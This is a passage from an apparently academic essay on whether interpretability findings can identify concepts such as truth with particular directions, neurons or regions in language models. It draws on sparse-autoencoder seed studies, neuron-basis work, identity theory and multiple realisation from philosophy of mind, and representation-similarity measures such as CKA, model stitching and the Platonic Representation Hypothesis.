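| Difference of averages | (1, 0) | 0° | +1 | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | (0.89, 0.45) | 27° | +0.56 | +0.56 |

Moving along any of the three directions raises truth, so a researcher who looked only at whether the model answered TRUE might accept any of them. The difference of averages is correct here only because the data are balanced. If 75% of the true statements and 25% of the false ones were formal, the difference would point along (1.3, 0.4), which is 17° off.

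Nobody knows the right direction in a trained model, so researchers compare the effects of candidate directions. In both LLaMA-2-13B and the AxBench comparison, the difference of averages steered the models much better than the probe's direction, although the two detected concepts about equally well. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on interpretability methods hosted by Stanford University, points out that sparse autoencoders did worse on AxBench than even simple baselines.

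### What Leibniz's law rules out

By Leibniz's law, two directions with different effects cannot both be the feature. But vectors on the same line can differ in effect, since adding (2, 0) has a larger effect than adding (1, 0). If the identity claim is about the line, researchers should compare directions at equal lengths, at the same layer and on the same inputs.

The law doesn't determine which candidate to keep, and all of them may be wrong. A large effect is not enough to identify the feature with a direction, as shown by the direction derived from likely and unlikely text in LLaMA-2-13B.

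A network may also use more than one direction for the same feature. Shi and colleagues distinguish the direction along which a feature enters an activation from the direction that a later calculation uses to read it. Suppose a network adds truth along (1, 0) and formality along (0.6, 0.8). If a later layer took the dot product with (1, 0), it would get the truth value plus 0.6 times the formality value, whereas with (1, −0.75) it would get truth alone. A well-trained network might therefore write truth along one direction and read it along another, 37° away. The two directions are not identical, so at most one of them can be the feature. It is hard to see what would settle which, and we can describe everything the network does with truth by giving both directions, without deciding.

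### Training the same dictionary again

Sparse autoencoders once seemed likely to settle such questions, because they don't depend on a researcher's choice of concept or labels. Some researchers hoped to use them to list every feature in a model and then check, for example, that the model would never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this hope seems to assume the network has a unique, objective decomposition. They tested this by training autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

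The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the features of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximise their average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is the dot product of two directions of length 1. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both.

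Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Larger dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Features with a cosine of 0.7 can count as shared even though they are about 46° apart, so a shared feature need not be the same direction in both dictionaries.

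The unshared features are not all noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A short description of the feature predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its partner in the other dictionary was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of 0.10.

How much the seed matters depends on the autoencoder's training method. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares training methods with five seeds each and about 60 active features per activation. In GPT-2, dictionaries that kept only the strongest features (the TopK method) shared 46.5% of their features between seeds, while those that penalised total strength shared 75.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 66.8% and 80.5%. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the autoencoder rather than the model. The method with the most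 agreement does not necessarily find the network's own features, since a method can make the same error every time.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear under a new seed. The average probability was about 0.75. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were half the size of the Pythia ones and only the decoders had to match. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never.

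The features that almost never reappeared also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some features from the rebuilt activations, fed the result back into the model, and measured how much worse it predicted the next word. Removing unstable features did less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely those were active. Unstable features also tended to track the surface of the text. Automatic descriptions of them mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. These results are somewhat reassuring for anyone who works with stable features, but they don't support the hope of a complete list of features.

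### Larger and smaller dictionaries

A researcher must also choose how many features the dictionary has. This choice would hardly matter if larger dictionaries only added new features to those in smaller ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether they do, using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

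One test of completeness was to insert features from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768 and check whether the smaller dictionary then rebuilt activations more accurately. Features unlike anything in the smaller dictionary tended to help. For example, the larger dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the closest feature in the smaller one had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart, so the smaller dictionary was missing information.

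Other features in the larger dictionary represented the same information as those in the smaller one, but divided it differently. Earlier work had found that one feature can split into several. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became separate features for its letters, its digits and encoded text. Leask and colleagues also found features that each resembled several features in the smaller dictionary. Sparsity explains why, because combined features let a dictionary describe the same thing with fewer active features. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but describing a blue square then takes two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one.

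Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein down into features for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a direction's parts picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

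The Einstein result alone doesn't show that GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining these parts, because an autoencoder will find some decomposition of almost any set of directions, and this one accounted for only 55% of the variance. The parts also resembled the features of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2, which is stronger evidence. Whether Einstein is one feature or six then depends on the size of the dictionary, and no experiment on GPT-2 has shown that one size is correct. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

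### How well nearly random directions score

Researchers could still defend one dictionary over another if it did better on the usual tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) checked whether these tests can detect that an autoencoder has learned the right directions. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. They froze the decoder's directions in one version and the encoder's in another. In a third, they let each decoder direction change only as long as its cosine with its starting direction was at least 0.8.

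These restricted versions scored nearly as well as the ordinary ones.

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions predict when features are active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| A few features pick out a named concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Share of variance in the rebuilt activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |

A direction that obeys the limit of 0.8 can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so 0.6 could reflect a good deal of learning. Even if it does, the tests barely distinguish a feature's own direction from one 53° away (a cosine of 0.6). They can show that a dictionary is useful, but they are poor evidence that its directions are the network's features.

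### The strong feature hypothesis

The hope of listing all of a network's features depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that the network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, each with a meaning that people can understand on its own. Plenty of evidence supports a weaker version, that networks encode some concepts as directions.

One objection is that a direction may have a role but no meaning of this kind. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nothing in its input or output corresponds to the counter. If a network had a direction like this, nobody could understand it just from a list of the texts on which it was active, because they would first have to understand the procedure.

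A network also doesn't need a separate state for everything it knows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can know something tacitly, just by being disposed to behave in the right way. A chess program might always move its knights legally without any state that stands for the rule. If it did have such a state, it would still need some way of applying the rule, and at some point that has to be a process rather than another stored rule.

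*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* adds that the features a model uses in its computation need not form a dictionary for its activations. For example, one later layer might respond to truth and another to the combination of truth and formality. The network would use both features, but reconstructing the activations as a sum of truth, formality and their combination would count the same thing twice.

These arguments undermine a common reason for believing the strong hypothesis, which is that researchers keep finding more features. A dictionary with one feature for every text in the training data would reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining anything. The arguments don't show that the hypothesis is false of any particular network.

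### Features that fill several dimensions

Some concepts can't be represented by a single direction, even if the network represents them explicitly. If the weekdays are evenly spaced around a unit circle, projecting them onto the direction of Monday gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A slightly different direction would distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, but no single direction could be used to count days. Advancing every day by one requires rotating the circle, whereas adding a vector along one direction shifts every point equally.

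The natural candidate for the weekday feature is therefore the plane that contains the circle. Any two directions at right angles in the plane describe it equally well, so two dictionaries might cover it with different sets of directions and both be correct. Engels and colleagues found such a circle in GPT-2 by considering a cluster of autoencoder features together.

This may explain much of the disagreement between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they filled a region of activation space that did reappear. They also built artificial data in which the true features occupied a region with few dimensions, and autoencoders recovered the region but not the individual directions. A researcher could then say that the feature is this region, and Leibniz's law would apply to regions as it does to lines.

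### The return to neurons

The directions discussed so far are ones that researchers obtain with a probe, an average or a second model, but a network also has units of its own. In this debate, a neuron is a unit inside a feed-forward network. It applies a non-linear function to its input, multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds the product to the running total. Researchers turned away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, gives superposition as a possible cause, in which a network with more features than neurons assigns each feature its own combination of neurons.

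*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata, who had helped find the early examples of neurons with unrelated jobs, considered each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called them poles. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

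Many jobs that seemed unrelated turned out to have a common history. One neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether this neuron has one job or several depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata grants that the percentages vary with this choice and with whether one includes weak activations.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the running total as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" both when it is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is active for the author of the fourth Gospel, although it looks like a mixture if one considers only what activates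 it.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) add further support in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. In a larger Qwen model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the feed-forward networks that the model selects for each token, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons have several meanings. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction in a large model may therefore involve many neurons, even if each has a clear meaning.

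Neurons have a special status among directions. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1 and apply ReLU, giving (1, 0). If we rotated the inputs by 45° before applying ReLU and rotated back afterwards, we would get (1, −1) instead. Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the network computes. The axes of the residual stream, the running total between layers, are arbitrary by comparison, because we can rotate all its activations and adjust the surrounding weights so that the model behaves almost exactly as before.

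This makes neurons a privileged set of units for describing the mechanism, but it doesn't follow that each concept is a neuron. The new findings mostly show that a typical neuron has one job, which leaves open whether several neurons represent the same concept. Identifying truth with a neuron would also require that only one neuron represents truth, and the evidence on facts suggests otherwise. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though steering models with neurons works about as well as steering them with trained methods.

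What a neuron represents also depends on the network's size and design. In Cammarata's image models, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars, much as autoencoder features split in larger dictionaries. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an earlier experiment in which changing the neurons' non-linear function raised the share with a clear interpretation from 35% to 60%, though it may have made other features harder to find. Neurons still have an advantage over autoencoder features, because the network's size and design are part of what is being studied, whereas the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary afterwards.

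### When directions can be recovered uniquely

Activations sometimes determine the directions of features. Suppose a layer's activations consist of two numbers and represent two features, each rarely present and independent of the other. On a plot, nearly all the nonzero activations then lie along one of two lines, which are the directions of the features. Now suppose the features are still independent but always present, their strengths follow the same bell curve, and their directions are at right angles. The plot then shows a round cloud, and every pair of perpendicular directions fits it equally well, however much data is collected.

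Roughly, unique recovery from a sample of activations requires the following.

- Each activation is a sum of fixed directions, with little else in it, and only a few features are present at a time.
- The features occur in varied combinations. If truth and formality always occurred together, the data would reveal only the sum of their directions.
- Different combinations of features give different activations. Shi and colleagues describe three directions in a plane at 120° to one another. If all three features are equally strong, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as when none is present.
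- The training method finds the right solution, and doesn't settle on another that rebuilds the activations as well or more sparsely.

Shi and colleagues call this kind of recovery "identification". They describe proofs that particular methods, including a variant of the sparse autoencoder, achieve it under explicit assumptions. They also describe an analysis in which the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only if those features are extremely sparse.

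Korznikov and colleagues show how much the training method matters. They made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time, and gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of features. When all the features were equally common, the TopK method recovered 99.9% of them, so the data evidently contained enough information to identify them. A closely related method, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three methods 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

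Nobody can run this check on a trained language model, because its true directions are unknown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 study in which standard methods found brain regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions. Similarly, interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

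If the conditions for unique recovery fail, or nobody can check them, a researcher can still report how well a direction predicts the concept on stated data and what changes when they add or remove it. If several seeds produce the same region but different directions within it, the researcher can attribute the concept to the region. They should not say that they have found *the* truth feature. This restriction matters little for many purposes. For example, the feature for Supreme Court citations can still help someone find citations in legal text, even if no other seed produces it.

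## Whether two networks can share one type of representation

Even if a researcher could identify truth with one direction in LLaMA-2-13B, we would still not know where other models represent truth. Another model's activations may have a different number of dimensions, so the same direction would not exist there. Researchers still generalise from a few models to "language models", which seems to assume that different networks can contain the same type of representation. Philosophers have argued about a similar assumption for brains since the 1950s.

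### The type identity theory

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), the philosopher U. T. Place defended the view that consciousness is a process in the brain. He thought this claim was like saying that someone's table is an old packing case, which one can only find out by looking at it, rather than like "a square is an equilateral rectangle", which is true by definition. His scientific parallel was lightning, which people could recognise long before they knew it was a motion of electric charges.

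A reliable correlation between two things is not enough to show that they are identical. The tides follow the stages of the moon, but nobody concludes that a record of the tides is a record of the moon's stages. According to Place, we identify lightning with moving charges because they explain why people see a flash. Similarly, to be identified with an experience, a brain process would have to explain what people report about that experience.

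The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* notes that Place spoke of constitution rather than identity. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and brain processes*, made the stronger claim that sensations are strictly identical with brain processes. He argued that a thing can be correlated only with something else, as footprints are with a burglar. If sensations were merely correlated with brain processes, science would need extra laws, unlike any other laws of nature, to connect them with arrangements of billions of neurons. Smart preferred identity because it is simpler.

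### Hunger in mammals and octopuses

If pain is a single type of brain state, then every creature in pain must be in that state. Putnam pointed out that the state would have to be possible in the brains of mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain, and impossible in any creature that cannot feel pain. He granted that evolution might have produced such a state, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals have nearly the same structure even though they evolved from different kinds of cell. But identity theorists meant their theory to cover every psychological state, so it fails if even one, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in a mammal and an octopus. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that at least one does.

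Multiple realisation is the idea that physically different systems can share a type of psychological state. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, gave three reasons to expect it. Different parts of a brain can serve the same function. For example, some right-handed people process language in the right hemisphere after an early brain injury. Distantly related species may have evolved similar psychologies separately, just as they have evolved similar body shapes. And people could probably build a machine that resembles an organism psychologically but not physically.

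An identity theorist could reply that being hungry is being in any one of a list of states, such as state M in mammals or state O in octopuses. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc. Block and Fodor added that one physical state may realise different psychological states on different occasions. If state O were hunger in octopuses but fear in some other animal, it would be on the lists for both hunger and fear, so any creature in state O would be both hungry and afraid.

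A list of the directions that represent truth in different networks has the same problem. The direction (0.6, 0.8) might represent truth in one network and formality in another. Naming the network beside each direction would avoid the contradiction, but the list would then only record separate findings and would not help anyone predict where a new network represents truth.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the kind a machine table defines. Block and Fodor objected that this criterion distinguishes too many states. Suppose two drinks machines each charge two coins, but one prints a receipt with the drink. Their S₂ states, which they enter after the first coin, have different outputs, so they are different states. Their S₁ states then differ too, because the first coin takes them to different next states. The machines therefore have no states in common, although most people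 would say that both can be waiting for a second coin. By the same criterion, two people could not have the same type of pain if one says "damn" after stubbing a toe and the other says "darn".

Two separately trained language models almost never give exactly the same probabilities for the next word. If we required a perfect functional isomorphism between the whole models, we would have to conclude that they share no types of state, so any useful comparison has to ignore some differences.

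### Sorting minds and brains equally finely

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that the case against type identity depends on ignoring differences between minds but not between brains. Putnam counted human and octopus hunger as the same mental state, although the two animals look for different foods in different ways, but he counted their brain states as different because of physical and chemical details. If we sort mental states and brain states equally coarsely, the two animals may share a type of each, though they may share neither if we sort both finely.

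Neuroscientists usually classify brains coarsely. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas by their cells and layers. He compared 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys and expected a similar organisation in humans. Brain-imaging studies average over people whose brains differ, which would produce no clear result if the same functions were in unrelated places in different people. *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999) adds that philosophers had neglected the purposes for which scientists classify brain states and psychological states.

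This is a good reply to the argument about hunger, but Brodmann's areas are weak evidence against multiple realisation in general. *Testing Multiple Readability*, a response to Bechtel and Mundale, objects that these areas are homologous, meaning that the species inherited them from a common ancestor. Related species can be expected to do the same thing with the same structure. A better test would use traits that evolved separately.

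Two chatbots fine-tuned from the same base model may share a truth direction because they inherited it from that model. Finding the same type of representation in two models trained from different random weights is better evidence that training tends to produce it, although the models may still have learned from much the same text.

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), set out a stricter test for multiple realisation. Things of types A and B are multiple realisers of a kind if they meet four conditions:

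- One scientific classification puts them in the same kind.
- Another classification puts them in different kinds.
- The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that put them together in the first.
- The difference between them is distinct from the ordinary variation within the kind.

For example, two corkscrews with different coloured handles are not multiple realisers, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. A small difference in handle length affects how a corkscrew works, but it is ordinary variation. A corkscrew with one lever and a corkscrew with two are multiple realisers, according to the review of *The Multiple Realization Book* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

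Many famous cases are weak evidence that different structures can perform the same function. Researchers redirected the visual nerves of some ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the ferrets could still see. But they saw less well than other ferrets, and the rewired area had developed some of the structure of the visual cortex. It therefore partly resembled a normal visual cortex in both structure and function. Memory is harder to dismiss as an example. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts the human hippocampus with the mushroom bodies of bees, which have a very different structure. Polger and Shapiro reply that "memory" covers several psychological kinds, and that the physical differences between species tend to match differences between these kinds.

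The review raises the concern that this makes identity too easy to achieve. Polger and Shapiro say that we cannot assume that a machine with a mind like ours would differ from a brain in relevant ways. But if a silicon chip can count as relevantly similar to a brain, the "physical" type they share must be very abstract and is hard to distinguish from a functional type. The concern seems justified, and it applies to networks too. If we define a truth feature as any direction that varies with truth and controls the model's answers, many networks may have one, but only because we defined the type by its function.

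### Rotating a network's directions

Suppose that a layer's activation is (1, 0), and that the next layer reads it by taking the dot product with (1, 0). The output is 1. If we rotate both by 90 degrees, the activation becomes (0, 1), the readout also becomes (0, 1), and the output is still 1. The same is true of every other activation *h* and readout *w*, because a rotation *R* preserves dot products:

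(*Rh*)·(*Rw*) = *h*·*w*.

The rotation has changed every direction in the layer, but the network gives the same outputs. If truth was along (1, 0) and formality along (0.6, 0.8), they are now along (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). It would be strange to say that the rotated network has lost its representation of truth, so a type of direction must include all the directions that such changes can turn into one another.

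But a rotation can turn any direction into any other, so a direction considered alone has no interesting type. The direction (0, 1) is the counterpart of the old truth direction because of its relations to everything else, including which statements produce it, how later layers use it and what angle it makes with the direction for formality.

Two networks may share types of representation even if the angles between their concept directions differ. Suppose that a layer stores truth *t* and formality *f* as (*t*, *f*), and a copy of the network stores them as (*t* + *f*, *f*). In the copy, truth is along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45 degrees rather than 90. The next layer can still recover truth with the readout (1, −1) and formality with (0, 1). The two networks share both types of representation if we allow every reversible linear change, but they do not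 share this pair if we allow only rotations.

The architecture rules out some of these changes. We cannot freely rotate neurons, because ReLU acts on each one separately, but we can reorder them, or double a neuron's input and halve its outgoing weights.

A transformer's residual stream allows rotations but usually not stretching along one axis, because most transformers divide an activation by its size before a layer processes it. Stretching would change that size by different factors for different activations.

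Researchers who compare neurons can therefore look for pairs of individual units, while those who compare residual streams have to allow at least for rotations. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 study that found such pairs of neurons in vision models with different designs and training data. The paired neurons, which the study called "Rosetta Neurons", responded to similar visual concepts.

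We can apply Polger and Shapiro's test to networks. Two networks that arrange the days of the week in a circle, but in different planes, are like corkscrews with handles of different colours, because the difference doesn't affect how they do the task. If one network rotates a circle to count days and another looks up each answer using seven unrelated codes, they differ in the feature that lets them answer, so they would be a good candidate for multiple realisation.

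### Centred kernel alignment

Networks do not come with a list of matching directions, so researchers often compare whole layers. A common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The researcher runs two networks on the same *n* inputs and subtracts each layer's average activation. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the resulting activations in one network and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ those in the other. For every pair of inputs, the researcher calculates *K*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ and *L*ᵢⱼ = *y*ᵢ·*y*ⱼ. These two tables show how similar each network makes the inputs, and CKA measures how well they agree:

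CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The result is between 0 and 1. The activations in the two networks can have different lengths, because the formula never compares *x* with *y* directly.

For example, suppose that four inputs produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in one network. The score depends on how the other network's activations differ from these, as follows.

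| Other network | CKA |
|---|---|
| All activations rotated by 90 degrees | 1 |
| First number doubled | 0.86 |
| First number multiplied by ten | 0.71 |
| Second number missing | 0.71 |

CKA treats two layers as the same if they differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of scale. It counts other stretches as differences, even though a later layer could easily compensate for them. A more serious limitation is that the largest differences between activations dominate the measure. In the last two rows, one network still has both variables and the other has lost one completely, but their scores are almost the same. A high CKA therefore doesn't show that two models share a particular concept, such as truth, if that concept accounts for little of the variation.

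A high score can also arise by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated activations get higher scores when they contain more numbers relative to the number of inputs. If two networks produced 4,096 independent random numbers for each of 1,024 inputs, their CKA would be about 4,096/(4,096 + 1,024), or 0.8. This is because, in both tables, each input's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with the other inputs.

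### Model stitching

Another approach is model stitching, which joins the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B. The researcher keeps the weights of both networks fixed and trains a simple layer between them to translate A's activations into ones that B can use. If the combined network does the task nearly as well as B, then A's activations contain what B's later layers need, in a form that the added layer can translate.

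In the rotation example, the added layer would only have to rotate the activation back. A linear layer could also undo the stretches that lower CKA. Under stitching, two layers therefore count as the same when a permitted translation between them preserves performance, no matter how much their geometry differs. According to Koepke and colleagues, a 2015 study used this approach to compare separately trained image networks and found that their early layers were more interchangeable than their later ones.

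Stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. If network A stores truth and formality and network B stores only truth, B's later layers can use A's activations, but A's later layers can't use B's if A's task requires formality. Sameness of type is symmetric, so a researcher who wants to claim it should stitch in both directions. As with alignment maps, the added layer also has to be simple, because a flexible one might compute the missing variable itself.

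### Whether models converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It states that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's theory that the objects we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

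The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes from 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, the paper compares the image's 10 nearest neighbours in a vision model with the caption's 10 nearest neighbours in a language model. The fraction of neighbours that the two sets share is called mutual *k*-nearest neighbours. Better language models agreed more with vision models on this measure, but the trend was weak when agreement was measured with centred kernel alignment (CKA).

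Gröger and colleagues tested this evidence by estimating how high each score would be by chance. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recalculated the score many times, and took the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if this is negative. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a τ of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Huh and colleagues had reported the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deep models because they have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues therefore selected the best match in each shuffled comparison as well.

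Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near one another, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

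Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbours match closely. With only 1,024 captions, two models may have the same neighbour because nothing more similar is available. With millions, a vision model might match a car to one photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches it to a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the number of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million, the share of neighbours common to the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger sets.

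The agreement was stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection to stay at 1% of the candidates, about the same share as ten neighbours out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues therefore think that the agreement Gröger and colleagues found is about broad categories, which seems the best reading of the two results. Vision and language models both separate cars from dogs, but they arrange the individual cars differently. More detailed captions helped only up to about 100–250 words.

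Language models agree much more closely with one another. Koepke and colleagues gave six of them image captions and compared how the models ordered the distances between images of the same category. The rank correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even across model families. This is encouraging for researchers who want to apply findings about one language model to another, though the captions described only what was in the pictures.

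Some of the similarity between language models may come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. The paper attributes the higher score to the shared design of transformers, and concludes that training makes models less alike. Untrained models may also score higher because they pass on similarities in their input, such as which texts contain the same words. A score of 0.612 is therefore not evidence by itself that training has led the models to the same representations.

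*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models. CKA was higher among the three that process text from left to right than between any of them and the fourth, FLAN-T5, whose encoder uses the text on both sides of each word. The nearest-neighbour measure did not show this division. Three of the four models grouped concepts that often occur together, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. The paper suggests that the models may share statistics about which words occur together more than they share meanings, but leaves the question open.

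The disagreement over convergence is partly about what should count as the same representation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the usual measures differ both in whether they compare small neighbourhoods or the whole arrangement, and in whether they compare distances or only which inputs are near each other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by the full set of criteria under which they match. This is more useful than choosing one measure as the test of sameness, because two models might share a type of representation if any linear transformation is allowed but not if only rotations are, and a researcher could report both facts.

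### Which claims need a shared type

Suppose a researcher has steered LLaMA-2-13B with its truth direction and wants to know whether this works in another model. They can repeat the experiment there, using a direction calculated from the other model's own activations. Neither finding depends on a shared type of representation. The researcher needs a shared type to predict the second result without doing the experiment, or to claim that language models in general represent truth in this way.

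How much two models must share depends on which finding we want to carry over from one to the other. We can expect some truth direction to steer the second model if we assume only that it has a direction with the same role. Reusing the first model's direction also requires a map between the two models' activations. A researcher could train a linear map on unrelated texts, use it to translate the truth direction, and check whether adding the result changes the second model's answers as the original changed the first's. Success would show that the models share this representation up to a linear change. Neither a high CKA nor successful stitching on another task can replace this test, since the models might match in most respects but differ in how they represent truth.

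The claim that a model and a person have the same concept also needs a shared type, here a type of content. Landau and Keren object to the Platonic hypothesis on the grounds that similar internal structures are not enough to establish what the structures represent. For example, if we paired one network's circle of weekdays with another's circle of musical notes, CKA would be 1 even though the networks represent different things. Two models might also agree about every statement because both track what people commonly believe, in which case neither would have a person's concept of truth.

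Comparisons with brain activity have the same limitation. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains and models approach the same representation of reality, as the convergence hypothesis claims, then larger models and models trained on both images and text should match brain data better. This is a reasonable test of convergence, but a better match would not show that a particular concept is the same in both.

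Comparing how the person and the model use the concept would be more informative. If both apply "car" to the same things, draw similar conclusions from it and correct similar mistakes, they share the concept at a coarse grain. They may still disagree about which cars are most alike, as vision and language models do. They can share the concept even if different types of physical state carry it in the brain and the network, and Putnam's argument gives us good reason not to require the same type.

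A claim about one model, such as that layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B represents truth, does not depend on whether any other network has a matching state. The operator of a truth monitor can therefore ignore whether networks share representations until the developer updates the model. If the operator then keeps using the direction found in the old version, they are assuming that the new version shares the old one's representation, and they should test the monitor again.

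## Whether research needs identity claims

In LLaMA-2-13B, activations at layer 15 predict whether a statement is true, and changing them changes the model's answers. Someone could accept both findings and still deny that representing a statement as true is identical to being in a certain state at layer 15. Philosophers have long argued about whether similar evidence about brains can show that mental states are identical to brain states, and some think no amount of evidence could.

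### The correlation objection

Jaegwon Kim argued in 1966 that any observation that confirms or refutes an identity between a mental state and a brain state does the same for the corresponding correlation. McCauley and Bechtel, in *Explanatory Pluralism and The Heuristic Identity Theory* (2013; first published in 2001), call this the correlation objection. "Correlation" here means that the two states always occur together, a much stronger relation than the correlations that probes find. If pain is a certain brain state, nobody can have one without the other, so a single exception would refute both the identity and the correlation. Every case in which the two occur together supports both equally.

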